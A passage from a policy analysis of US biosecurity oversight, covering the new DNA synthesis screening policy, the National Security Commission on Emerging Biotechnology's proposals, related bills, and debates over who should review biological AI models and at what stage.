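The biggest improvement on the 2024 framework is that NIST will check whether screening works, so the government no longer has to rely on companies' own claims. A single official list of dangerous sequences should also make decisions more consistent. In 2010, the government rejected requests for such a database because it could not yet find objective criteria for deciding what to include.

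The policy is also stricter about benchtop machines. The 2024 framework dealt with their sale, while the new policy requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It allows some offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Grantees who violate the rules can lose their funding immediately and go without federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will probably respond by controlling purchases centrally, which may be simpler than asking every laboratory to check the list of suppliers.

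Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by *Science* magazine. But he doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers. The survey by Gillum and colleagues found that many of these officers already had little support.

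### What the policy leaves out

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The May 2025 order was meant to cover private research, but the final policy only encourages suppliers to apply the rules to all orders. Helena had asked for mandatory screening that extended beyond publicly funded scientists, so the policy delivers only part of what Helena called the "essential first step".

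The gap may be smaller in practice. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organization, found that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of US customers for the double-stranded DNA used to build genes. A supplier that wants their business has to set up screening anyway and may find it easiest to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes companies will. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and federal grantees are already among the easiest customers to identify. Much of the policy's value against deliberate misuse therefore depends on suppliers voluntarily screening other customers.

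The new controls apply only to newly sold equipment, so they also omit benchtop machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy these machines back but does not require them to. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

The policy also places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models, because it checks designs when someone makes the DNA. This avoids arguments over which models are dangerous, but it means DNA screening cannot replace model testing or managed access. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in Wang's article that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. She supports screening as one of many measures and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

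Even strong supporters of screening expect it to need constant revision. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that AI and new laboratory methods could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they say they would give it lower priority.

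#### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A law could cover the whole US market and would be harder for a future president to undo. NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197. The combined bill would apply to all DNA providers and resellers, and to all manufacturers of benchtop synthesis machines, whoever their customers are. The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screening systems.

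NTI hopes Congress will pass the combined bill early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Legislators in New York and California have also proposed screening laws. State laws could come sooner, but suppliers would have to follow different rules in different states.

US rules can also influence foreign companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so many suppliers abroad would adopt screening to keep selling to them. The United Kingdom issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Union is considering a law that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there to screen orders, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

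## The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's proposals

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) was first concerned that China would overtake the United States in biotechnology, while the other four organizations started with the risk that someone would misuse biology. The NSCEB also wanted better biosecurity, partly because it thought the existing rules burdened American scientists without anyone knowing how much safety they added.

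### The race with China

The Commission's final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), argues that the Chinese government made biotechnology a strategic priority 20 years ago and that the United States must act within three years or risk falling behind for good. AI and automation are turning biology into a form of engineering. The Commission expects the countries that master this engineering to control important medicines, crops and materials, and worries that an adversary could also use it to make weapons.

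In a 2024 survey by an industry group, 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies already relied on firms based in China for at least part of their manufacturing. In response to this dependence, the Commission proposed to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down", with at least $15 billion in federal funding over five years.

The Commission's proposals are urgent largely because it expects biotechnology to have a sudden breakthrough like the release of ChatGPT, and it believes that if China gets there first, the United States will never catch up. If so, even a few months of safety review could leave the United States permanently behind. But a lead in AI tools may not last long, since an open competitor to AlphaFold 3 appeared within six months. Factories and trained workers take longer to replace, so the argument for urgency is stronger for manufacturing than for AI models.

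BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* describes the Commission as treating biotechnology as a zero-sum game. That is mostly fair, although one of the four guiding principles in the Commission's final report is to work with other countries, including China "where prudent", on standards to prevent accidents and misuse. The Commission has since become more pessimistic, writing in its later *Discussion Papers* that the three-year estimate needed updating because Chinese companies were beginning to outpace American ones in developing new medicines.

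The Commission wanted government oversight of biotechnology that could find risks early and change quickly. It argued that officials usually notice a problem late and then stop research abruptly, so scientists lose time, money and public trust.

### The options in the 2024 white paper

The Commission's staff had applied this thinking to AI in January 2024 in *Policy Options for AIxBio*, a short white paper written with input from the commissioners. It lists 11 options the Commission was considering, not official recommendations. Seven were ways to promote innovation, such as dedicated computing power and a national network of cloud laboratories. The other four concerned oversight and future risks.

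The most ambitious proposal was an independent group to assess the risks of AI models used in biology. Congress would authorize NIST to set up and oversee the group in consultation with the intelligence agencies. Its experts, drawn from universities and companies, would understand both biology and computer science. They would adapt each assessment to the type of model and the biological risk, because models change too fast for a fixed procedure. Staff also wanted the group to work quickly and consistently, so that assessments would not stifle innovation.

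The paper did not give the group any power over developers. It did not require them to submit their models, or describe what would happen if the group found one dangerous.

Staff also suggested guidance on publishing code from potentially harmful models. Federal agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health, would write it with AI developers and scientific journals. The same group could advise on safeguards for models that anyone can use.

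The intelligence agencies would assess emerging threats and possible countermeasures every year, with help from academic and industry experts. The assessments would be public, possibly with a classified annex, and would provide the justification for new kinds of oversight. Officials could then respond to evidence as it appeared, but the agencies would first have to hire more people trained in both AI and biology.

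Finally, a new office would compare American biotechnology with that of rival countries. Staff considered this critical because it would let the government "calibrate" its oversight of AI in biology and avoid giving up any competitive advantage.

### Whether competition should set the rules

In their April 2024 response, Hopkins and colleagues objected to that last point. They agreed that the government should know how American biotechnology compares with its rivals', but they did not want oversight to rest mainly on competitive analysis. They argued that the main aim should be to protect the public from the worst risks, especially pandemics, and that a successful policy would also leave room for a strong biotechnology industry.

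Competitive analysis can help officials judge whether a restriction will work, but it is a poor guide to how much danger the public should accept. For example, evaluators might find that an American model could help adapt an animal virus to humans, when a Chinese company has already released a similar model. Restricting the American model might achieve little if anyone can download the Chinese one, but the Chinese release does not make the American model any safer.

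Hopkins and colleagues also asked for a clearer division between routine and risky models. They accepted that most assessments should be quick, but wanted more rigorous ones for tools that make it cheaper, faster or easier to build a pandemic virus or give a pathogen dangerous new properties. They wanted the Commission to state in advance that the independent group would identify the most serious risks and decide which models to cover, so that people with suitable experience would be appointed to it. They also doubted that guidance on publication would come early enough to prevent harm.

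The white paper had proposed an international working group within an alliance such as the Five Eyes, which links the United States with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The four organizations also wanted a wider forum, because other countries are developing these tools and a pandemic would spread beyond the alliance. They warned that intelligence cannot reduce the risks it reveals.

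The Commission does not appear to have replied directly. Its final report kept the proposal for an office to analyze global competition. The report's biosecurity section does not repeat the idea of calibrating oversight to competition, but it cites China's progress to argue that the United States should not improve its biosecurity rules "in stops and starts".

### What the final report recommends

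The Commission published its final report, with 49 recommendations to Congress, on April 8, 2025. In recommendation 4.4a, part of the biosecurity section *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the Commission recommends that Congress "direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure, and responsible biotechnology research and innovation". This wording commits Congress to very little. The Commission's criticism of the current system and its preferred solution, a new federal body, are more substantive.

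The Commission argued that the government relies too much on moratoriums and on lists of dangerous organisms. Moratoriums stop useful work as well as risky work. Lists suit well-understood pathogens but work less well for new or poorly understood ones. Pannu and colleagues had found the same weakness in using lists to test AI models.

The rules also change slowly. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on DNA screening and 10 to modernize its oversight of dual-use research. It does not routinely check whether its rules work, so it does not know how much safety they provide or how much research they prevent. This criticism is persuasive whether or not one accepts the Commission's view of China, because a regulator needs this information both to tighten weak rules and to remove useless ones.

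#### AI models

The biosecurity section's specific proposals mostly treat AI as a potential way to improve biosecurity. For example, the new body would fund research on using machine learning to judge whether an unfamiliar sequence or organism is dangerous. The section uses the government's response to ChatGPT as an example of acting too late, and it notes that AI-powered protein design has made older policies inadequate. But it does not recommend mandatory testing of AI models, which Hopkins and colleagues had requested.

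#### Biological data

The Commission wanted researchers to have more data, so it proposed that the Department of Energy create a "Web of Biological Data", a single place to find high-quality datasets. NIST would write standards for making biological data ready for AI models, as well as standards for biosafety and biosecurity. NSCEB's *Technical Glossary* (2025), an appendix to its report, puts the cost of NIST's work at $640 million over five years.

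The commission also proposes that Congress prevent China from obtaining large or sensitive collections of American biological data. The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues instead sorts data by what an AI model could learn from it about dangerous viruses. Keeping a dataset out of China would not stop someone in the United States from using it to train a dangerous model.

#### Federal organization

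A National Biotechnology Coordination Office within the Executive Office of the President would coordinate the agencies' work on competition and regulation. The president would appoint its director. The office would be separate from the new biosecurity body but would work closely with it.

The table shows what happened to the main options in the white paper.

| Option in January 2024 | Final report in April 2025 |
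|---|---|
| Independent group, overseen by NIST, to assess AI models | Changed: a new federal body would assess risks across biotechnology |
| Guidance on publishing potentially harmful code | Absent from the biosecurity section |
| Yearly intelligence assessments of AI and biology | Absent from the biosecurity section, which relies on continual assessment by the new body and reports from scientists and companies |
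| Office to compare the United States with its rivals | Kept, with the added task of looking ahead |
| Central office for biological data | Changed: the Department of Energy would run the Web of Biological Data |
| National network of cloud laboratories | Kept |

The Commission kept more of its options for helping researchers than of those for overseeing AI models. But its proposals for biosecurity as a whole became more ambitious, since the new body would have powers that the white paper did not propose for the independent group.

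### A single federal body for biosecurity

The Commission had already proposed a narrower version in *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), when it asked Congress to put one organization in charge of securing DNA synthesis. That organization would set basic security requirements, run exercises to find weaknesses, and use the results to improve the rules.

The 2025 proposal extended this approach to biotechnology in general. The Commission cited earlier plans for a national agency, including one from the Scowcroft Institute, which had also signed the joint response. It considered the Department of Commerce the logical home because the department promotes innovation, focuses on security, and already includes NIST.

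The body would have five main jobs:

- Identify new risks and gaps in oversight, partly through whistleblowers and a system for reporting problems without blame.
- Pay for research on biosecurity and biosafety, and test new methods in a controlled setting.
- Develop good practices and train people to use them.
- Bring existing policies together and enforce them.
- Work with other countries on standards and share information.

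Putting one body in charge would reduce duplication. The Commission found that several agencies inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different schedules. Many of these agencies also see biosecurity as peripheral to their main work.

#### Who would review research

The new body would immediately take over the program that controls who may hold dangerous pathogens, such as highly pathogenic avian influenza, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture now run jointly. It would also enforce screening of DNA orders. Later, it would license high-containment laboratories and accredit biosafety staff. Comprehensive licensing would presumably also cover private laboratories, which rules tied to federal grants often miss.

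The university's committee would probably still review the project, since the Commission does not propose abolishing local review and mentions dual-use research of concern only as an example of slow policymaking. The new body would update "other biosecurity and biosafety policies" over time, so it might eventually write the rules the committee follows.

The proposal would change little at first for a university group building a protein model. The Commission wants the body to fund methods that help biosafety officers handle projects that "do not fit neatly into existing policies". An officer could use these methods to review a model, but the proposal would not require the group to request a review.

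If a single body overlooked a risk, there might be no other agency responsible for catching it. Commerce's culture of promoting industry, which the Commission counts as an advantage, could also make the body reluctant to restrict a promising product. Congress could make that less likely by giving the body protected funding and a director whom the secretary of commerce could not easily overrule.

#### NTI's support

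NTI endorsed the proposal in September 2025. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a discussion on Capitol Hill that month with Senator Todd Young, the Commission's chair, and a member of the Commission's staff. NTI went further than the Commission by asking Congress to have the new agency close gaps in the oversight of dual-use research. It wanted the agency to be independent and to cover human, animal and plant health. The agency would coordinate on AI with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would get at least $8 million a year to develop safety standards for AI in biology.

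NTI also wanted every federal agency that funds or conducts dual-use bioscience research to consider biosecurity before funding a project. One lead agency would set common practices for these reviews, so funders would have to review proposals themselves rather than leave that to universities. NTI suggested spending 1 to 2 percent of federal biotechnology investment on biosecurity and biosafety, or $150 million to $300 million of the Commission's proposed $15 billion.

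### What reached Congress

By August 2026, members of Congress had taken bipartisan action on 40 of the Commission's recommendations, and 26 provisions reflecting them had become law, according to NSCEB (2026). These figures cover the Commission's whole program, including manufacturing and defense, and include provisions that only partly reflect a recommendation. The Commission's oversight proposals made much less progress, and Congress had not created the single biosecurity body by late 2026.

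S. 3741, the DNA screening bill that Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, comes closest to the Commission's proposals. According to a summary by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the bill calls for a plan to consolidate oversight, potentially under one government entity. It would also create a "sandbox" where companies and researchers could test new biosecurity tools and rules without immediate penalties. Both ideas resemble the Commission's, but Congress would still have to decide whether to carry out the consolidation plan.

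#### Defense legislation

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so the act is a convenient way to enact smaller proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the fiscal year 2026 act in December 2025. The act requires the Department of Defense to set up a Biotechnology Management Office and write a strategy for assessing the security implications of new biotechnologies. McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) notes that the office gets no new source of funding.

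The act also requires a standard framework for assessing AI models that the department uses, but the requirement is not specific to biology. The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and must not be used only for research. A specialized protein model in a military laboratory would therefore probably be exempt from the mandatory assessments.

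Section 1654 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the department to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would bar it from buying models inconsistent with that framework. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) also lists a request for a briefing on how American biotechnology compares with that of the country's closest competitors, including China.

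Unlike the 2024 white paper's independent group, Section 1654 includes a consequence for a model that fails. But it would affect only developers that want to sell to the Pentagon, and most academic groups give their biological models away. It was not yet law in mid-October 2026. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House had passed its own defense bill by 216 votes to 212, while Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

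NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* matches 13 biotechnology amendments filed by House members to the Commission's proposals. One would have created the National Biotechnology Coordination Office, but none corresponded to recommendation 4.4a. This may be partly because defense bills go through the armed services committees, while other committees handle much of civilian research. Representative Ro Khanna, a member of the Commission, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) that much work remained on matters that other committees control.

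#### Money and enforcement

The House Appropriations Committee's spending plans for fiscal year 2027 include up to $6 million for NIST to develop and validate DNA screening standards, according to NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process*. The committee also told the Department of Commerce to recommend ways to oversee and enforce screening, and to report on gaps in its legal authority to ensure that everyone complies.

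That report could help justify the single body the Commission proposed, because Commerce does not yet have the powers such a body would need. The November 2026 DNA screening policy still divides the work among NIST, two other departments and law enforcement.

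## Who should review the work, and at what stage

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) wanted a single federal body to oversee biotechnology, while Oliver Crook wanted a committee at every institution. The table lists the main proposals roughly by date. "Supplemented" means that a proposal would add a new check without changing the existing dual-use committees, whether or not the proposal mentions them.

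| Proposal | Who reviews | Stage | What it covers | Binding? | Dual-use committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helena, 2023 | DNA suppliers; independent reviewers | DNA orders; pathogen research | All DNA orders; research on enhanced pandemic pathogens | Yes for DNA | Kept, with independent review added |
| Crook, December 2023 | Each institution's elected committee | Research, development and deployment | Models above a federal threshold or classed as DURC | No | Supplemented |
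| Moulange and Rose, December 2023 | Federal agencies | Once there is a model to test | Biological AI tools | No | Supplemented |
| Alexanian, December 2023 | Laboratory operators | Before an experiment runs | Users and experiments in automated laboratories | Not at first | Supplemented |
| NSCEB staff options, January 2024 | Independent group under NIST; journals and developers | No set stage for models; publication for code | AI models used in biology; potentially harmful code | No | Supplemented |
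| Hopkins and colleagues, April 2024 | Federal government; developers, with federal audits | Before funding; before deployment | Potentially harmful algorithms; models with significant dual-use risks | Yes for testing | Supplemented |
| *AI and biosecurity*, August 2024 | Independent evaluators under a federal agency | Before release | Biological models that used very large amounts of computing power or sensitive data | Yes | Supplemented |
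| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, December 2024 | Institutional committees and funders; then evaluators | Before development; before release | Biological models that meet any of three criteria | Only if regulators or funders require it | Extended to models |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, brief to Congress | Institutions, under federal rules | Before and during research | In silico research, including private work | Yes | Kept and extended |
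| NSCEB final report, April 2025 | A single federal body | Continual | Biotechnology in general | Yes | Kept at first |
| NTI, advice to Congress, September 2025 | Funding agencies | Before funding | Dual-use bioscience research | Yes, for agencies | Supplemented |
| NTI framework, January 2026 | Developers and platforms | Before release; at each request for access | Biological AI tools | No | Supplemented |

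None of these proposals would abolish the university committees, though the Commission's federal body might eventually rewrite their rules.

### Organizations that support several designs

The Federation of American Scientists published Crook's voluntary checklists in December 2023 and joined a request for mandatory testing four months later. The 2023 collection presents its contributors' own ideas, and the two approaches are compatible because a university could use checklists for ordinary models while a federal agency audited the most capable ones.

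NTI signed the same request for mandatory testing, but its own framework lets developers rate their tools and decide whom to trust. The two documents may differ because they were written with different models in mind. Hopkins and colleagues wanted compulsory tests for models with significant dual-use risks, while NTI's framework has to work for small academic groups without legal enforcement.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supports nearly every design for review. Under its proposals, a committee might review a model when its developers plan it, an evaluator might assess it when they finish it, and a DNA synthesis company would check any order based on the model's output. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan recommended layering reviews in this way at a 2025 workshop on computational biology. The National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation*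 (2025), a chapter of the workshop's proceedings, describes his "Swiss cheese" approach, in which every layer has holes but several together stop most misuse.

Layered review also needs a rule for disagreements between reviewers. A university committee might approve a model that a federal evaluator later wants to restrict. Under the law proposed in *AI and biosecurity*, the federal agency's decision would prevail. Without such a law, the developer would decide whether to restrict the model.

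### Universities or the federal government

Inglesby and colleagues argued that a university knows its own projects best and can respond when they change. A quick response is especially useful for computational work. The National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025) reports that one workshop participant thought the review process for laboratory experiments would be too cumbersome for computational projects, which would often outpace it.

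But a committee can only use its local knowledge if it understands the project. The University of California told the White House in 2023 that review committees rarely include anyone with expertise in computational science. The university has ten research campuses and six medical schools, so smaller institutions would probably find it even harder to recruit such people. Committee members are not paid for reviewing, and a federal cap on administrative costs makes it nearly impossible to pay for enough extra staff from grants.

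The university suggested that federal health agencies look for dual-use concerns when they review grant proposals, so that every institution would face the same standard. If the government insisted on local review of computational work, the university wanted detailed guidance, training, decision trees and a federal contact for questions.

MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, also worried about uneven expertise. Some institutions have whole departments that work on pathogens and biosecurity, while others have one person overseeing everything. MITRE suggested that institutions flag any doubtful project and let the funding agency make the final decision. This would suit a small college, but MITRE warned that unclear criteria could lead institutions to send every project to the agency. That seems likely for AI models, since reviewers can seldom be sure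 what a new model will do.

The Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) would leave institutions to identify risky research and have the National Institutes of Health check their work. The agency would spot-audit institutions, publish anonymized findings and perhaps certify those that reported properly. Certification could count in their favor when they applied for grants. Institutions that needed help could ask for oversight money in their grant applications, which would answer part of the University of California's complaint.

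Audits would also reduce the inconsistency between institutions that EBRC predicted. Biosafety staff had the same worry at a workshop described in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). One participant expected scientists to become "wordsmiths" who describe their projects in ways that avoid review. The participants were discussing laboratory research, but a vague description would probably hide even more about a model, because a biosafety officer would have no physical samples to inspect.

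Funders also probably know too little to take over the review. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that government funders may lack the motivation or expertise to control access to research capabilities on their own, and would ask research institutions for advice. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which both funds and builds biological models, said that funders are less able to analyze a model's risks than the researchers who build it. Imperiale replied that researchers know their subject but often overlook the dangers, and admitted that he had not known about the Biological Weapons Convention before joining a federal biosecurity board. If all three are right, moving the review to another organization will achieve little unless somebody trains the reviewers.

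Universities and funding agencies both have conflicts of interest when they review research. A university benefits from its scientists' grants and publications, and a funding agency wants the projects it chose to succeed. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed an independent board for pathogen data partly for this reason.

#### Reviews that already happen

Some institutions have started reviewing computational work without waiting for a federal requirement. The Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research institute in Michigan, sets out its rules in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025). Its scientists need permission to study a listed pathogen or toxin on a computer only if they can reasonably anticipate one of nine effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or harder to detect.

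Scientists who anticipate such an effect must tell a vice president which agent and effect are involved, and wait for approval before starting. The vice president consults the biosafety committee and other experts as needed, and tries to reply within 60 days. Scientists with approved projects must follow a risk mitigation plan and report every year. Anyone who breaks the rules could lose the project or their job.

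This policy is stricter than Crook's proposal because the vice president can refuse permission. It also applies to all research at the institute, whoever pays for it. But it relies on scientists to notice the risk in their own work, and one employee of the institute makes the final decision. The policy also starts from a list of agents. A general protein model might be trained on millions of sequences, a few of them from listed viruses, and it is unclear whether that training would count as research "involving" those viruses.

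Lawrence Livermore, which has far more expertise than most universities, is extending its reviews of dual-use and pandemic pathogen research to computational projects, such as designing antibodies to protect soldiers. Most projects combine computing with experiments, so staff make daily decisions about releasing data and models, often with other agencies, companies and universities. Brase said that staff "definitely do not have the tools" or policies to make those decisions consistently. University committees would therefore probably need shared standards as well as computational experts.

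Companies can also set up their own reviews. EvolutionaryScale, which developed the protein model ESM3, tests its models internally and then asks outside experts whether a release would make harm more likely and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop that the experts agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks.

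Twist Bioscience and Microsoft's report on how AI-designed proteins could evade DNA screening drew widely varying opinions from reviewers, depending on their tolerance for risk, according to James Diggans of Twist. The most cautious reviewers can have an outsized influence, because authors remove information until everyone is satisfied.

Reviewers' instructions may matter as much as who employs them. EvolutionaryScale wrote the instructions and recruited the experts for a review of its own product. A federal review could reduce this conflict of interest.

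Many developers have no review at all. MITRE pointed out that the private sector has no equivalent of a university's review board, and it wanted a separate policy process for computational research that would include private AI developers. The lack of local committees at companies is the strongest argument for a federal reviewer, at least for companies' work.

#### A test of the reviewers

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement about review at universities. Researchers could collect the original plans for several dozen models that evaluators have since tested, and give those plans to university committees of different sizes, federal grant officers and a panel of specialists. The researchers would measure how often reviewers agreed, how long they took, how many dangerous models they caught and how many harmless ones they would have delayed.

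If the committees did nearly as well as the specialists, there would be little reason to move reviews to Washington. If committees at large universities did well and those at small ones did badly, MITRE's system of referring doubtful cases would make more sense. The audits that the Institute for Progress proposed could supply some of this evidence from real reviews.

### Before funding or before publication

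The guidance that NSCEB staff proposed on publishing potentially harmful code would mainly apply at the end of a project. The staff also wanted publishers to think carefully about what they make public.

Hopkins and colleagues agreed that such guidance should exist but predicted that relying heavily on it would be "a failed strategy". By the time scientists submit a paper, they have usually shared the work with collaborators and copied it to several devices, often without security measures. Publishers also do not want to decide what is too dangerous to print, and have often asked the government to make those decisions earlier. Hopkins and colleagues wanted the federal government to review potentially harmful algorithms before anyone funds or starts the work. They also wanted a clear procedure for preventing the open release of any dangerous project that still reached publication.

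#### What journals have managed to stop

Experience with journals mostly supports this argument. In 2011, two research teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board that included Imperiale first recommended withholding details of the mutations. Imperiale says that the journals, the researchers and the National Institutes of Health did not follow that advice, and that a World Health Organization panel supported full publication because of its value to public health. The altered viruses already existed by then, so the dispute was only about who else would learn how to make them.

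The American Society for Microbiology later set up a committee to examine worrying papers submitted to its journals. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the committee has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper over safety or security. That could mean dangerous papers are rare or that the committee is reluctant to reject them. Imperiale considered publication "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous work, and noted that authors can keep submitting a rejected paper to other journals until one accepts it.

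Even a careful review can fail because of a simple mistake. According to the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), reviewers tried to censor an article by Sean Ekins and colleagues about using AI to design toxic molecules, but it then appeared online by accident and remained freely available for a month.

Journals have even less control over AI models than over papers. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that developers can post code, data and model weights at any time, and that many do not care about publishing a paper. Thousands of people might download a model before a journal finishes a months-long review of the paper describing it.

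Publication checks still have some value. Kenneth Oye of MIT described how an editor at *Science* handled a paper on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The journal had no policy for such work, so the editor consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and limited what the journal printed. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, which publishes journals, said journals can and should act as gatekeepers but need a way to know what to worry about. The Commission's guidance could have helped them recognize it.

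#### What an early review would miss

Before a project is funded, reviewers can judge only its plan. AlphaFold began as a prediction tool, and other scientists later used it to design new proteins. A workshop participant cited this as an example of a capability that a tool's designers could not have anticipated. A government reviewer reading the original proposal would probably not have anticipated it either.

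Early review also requires funders who are willing to ask about risks. NTI launched the Bio Funders Compact in 2024 to persuade governments, foundations and investors to consider biosecurity before they pay for research. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations and Sentinel Bio were among the first to sign. Jaime Yassif of NTI said that funders' reviews can catch risks before research begins, especially outside the United States, but acknowledged significant gaps in assessing computational work.

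Review before funding is best for deciding whether to collect dangerous data or train a model on it. Testing before release is better for finding out what the finished model can do. Journals can help with papers and datasets not yet posted elsewhere, but they are poorly placed to control models.

Two studies would show whether this division is right. The first would compare when developers posted their models' weights with when they submitted papers to journals. If most weights came out first, even excellent publication guidance could do little to limit their spread. The second would give reviewers the original grant applications for models that later proved to have worrying capabilities, mixed with applications for harmless ones. If reviewers could not tell them apart, the money for reviewing applications would be better spent on testing models before release.

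### Sorting projects by risk

The National Academies held the workshop on April 3–4, 2025, with funding from the National Science Foundation. The organizers wanted to discuss how scientists share computational research, not whether they should conduct it, but many participants argued that decisions about sharing depend on earlier ones. The proceedings record individual opinions, not a consensus.

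Several participants favored a tiered system in which most projects would pass quickly. Researchers would answer a few questions, such as whether a model could make a pathogen more virulent, and a "yes" would lead to a closer review. Groups also discussed registering projects in advance, including low-risk ones. They did not settle who would run the register, which might be a body like the existing university committees or a new outside body with a broader reach. Participants also suggested an advisory group, perhaps made up of federal agencies, to help with difficult cases.

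Tiers would spare ordinary biology from long reviews, the universities' main fear in 2023. But Brase doubted that tiers would work for releasing some products. Brase argued that people either have access to a biological design system or they do not, and that the developer loses control once anybody has it. This is true of downloaded weights, but less so of a model available only through an API.

Tiered systems also have trouble with research that is harmless by itself but not in combination with other work. One participant imagined a published study on how to get from A to B and a new one on how to get from B to C. Each might pass review, although together they show how to get from A to C. A committee that sees only its own university's projects would easily miss this, so a federal reviewer or a shared register would have an advantage.

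### The defense of open sharing

Other participants worried more about the harm restrictions could do. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins recalled that a National Academies committee had considered the same problem during the Cold War, when officials feared that American physics would help the Soviet Union build missiles. The committee concluded that the country would be safer if its scientists made progress openly than if they kept their work secret.

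Gronvall also argued that scientists know too little about the H5N1 virus now spreading in birds and cows because research on it has been so difficult. This is a good argument against broad limits on experiments, but a weaker one against checking who downloads a particular model, because such checks would not affect most influenza research.

Feilim Mac Gabhann, also of Johns Hopkins, said that 98 percent of published studies in computational science share their code. Gitter wanted openness to remain the default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Gitter accepted that some research might be too harmful to do at all, and wanted developers to consider this possibility long before release.

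Oye warned that restricting knowledge can also make reviewers less effective, because editors and biosafety officers need access to new research to judge its dangers. A federal panel with access to restricted work could avoid this problem, but a small university's committee might not get that access.

Imperiale questioned whether openness should still be the default, since dangerous biology has become cheaper and easier to do since scientists adopted that norm, and researchers already accept limits on sharing data about human subjects. Steinn Sigurðsson of Pennsylvania State University, who works with a preprint server that receives about 20,000 papers a month, thought restrictions usually delay the spread of information without preventing it. One participant pointed out that slowing dangerous work could still give research on vaccines and other countermeasures a head start, but those researchers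 would need access first.

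## How much risk the tools pose, and whether limits on them hold

The case for slowing this research depends on how much AI already helps people cause biological harm and whether limits on the tools work. Little evidence existed on either point when the first proposals appeared in 2023. Much more exists now, although some of the best of it concerns models that developers have since replaced.

### What biological tools can design

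For the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee assessed how much AI tools trained on biological data add to what someone could do without them. It considered three harmful uses:

- **Designing toxins and other molecules.** Tools could already do this, and some of the designs might evade DNA screening. But the harm would probably stay local, since a toxin does not spread from person to person.
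- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Tools might predict a few specific features related to virulence. A shortage of data and the complexity of the biology limited them.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee found that AI helps mostly with ideas and designs. Someone still has to build and test the organism, and the tools do not necessarily make that easier. This supports Helena's decision to put DNA screening first.

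The finding about toxins shows a gap in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's priority tests, which would miss the one harmful use that tools were already highly capable of. The Center's order of priorities is still defensible, since a pandemic could kill far more people than a toxin.

The finding about new viruses is already partly out of date. Researchers have used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked, though the designs were based on a small, well-known virus (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). As of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues add that an unfamiliar genome is not dangerous in itself, because a pandemic virus would also need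 to replicate well in people, spread between them and evade their immune systems.

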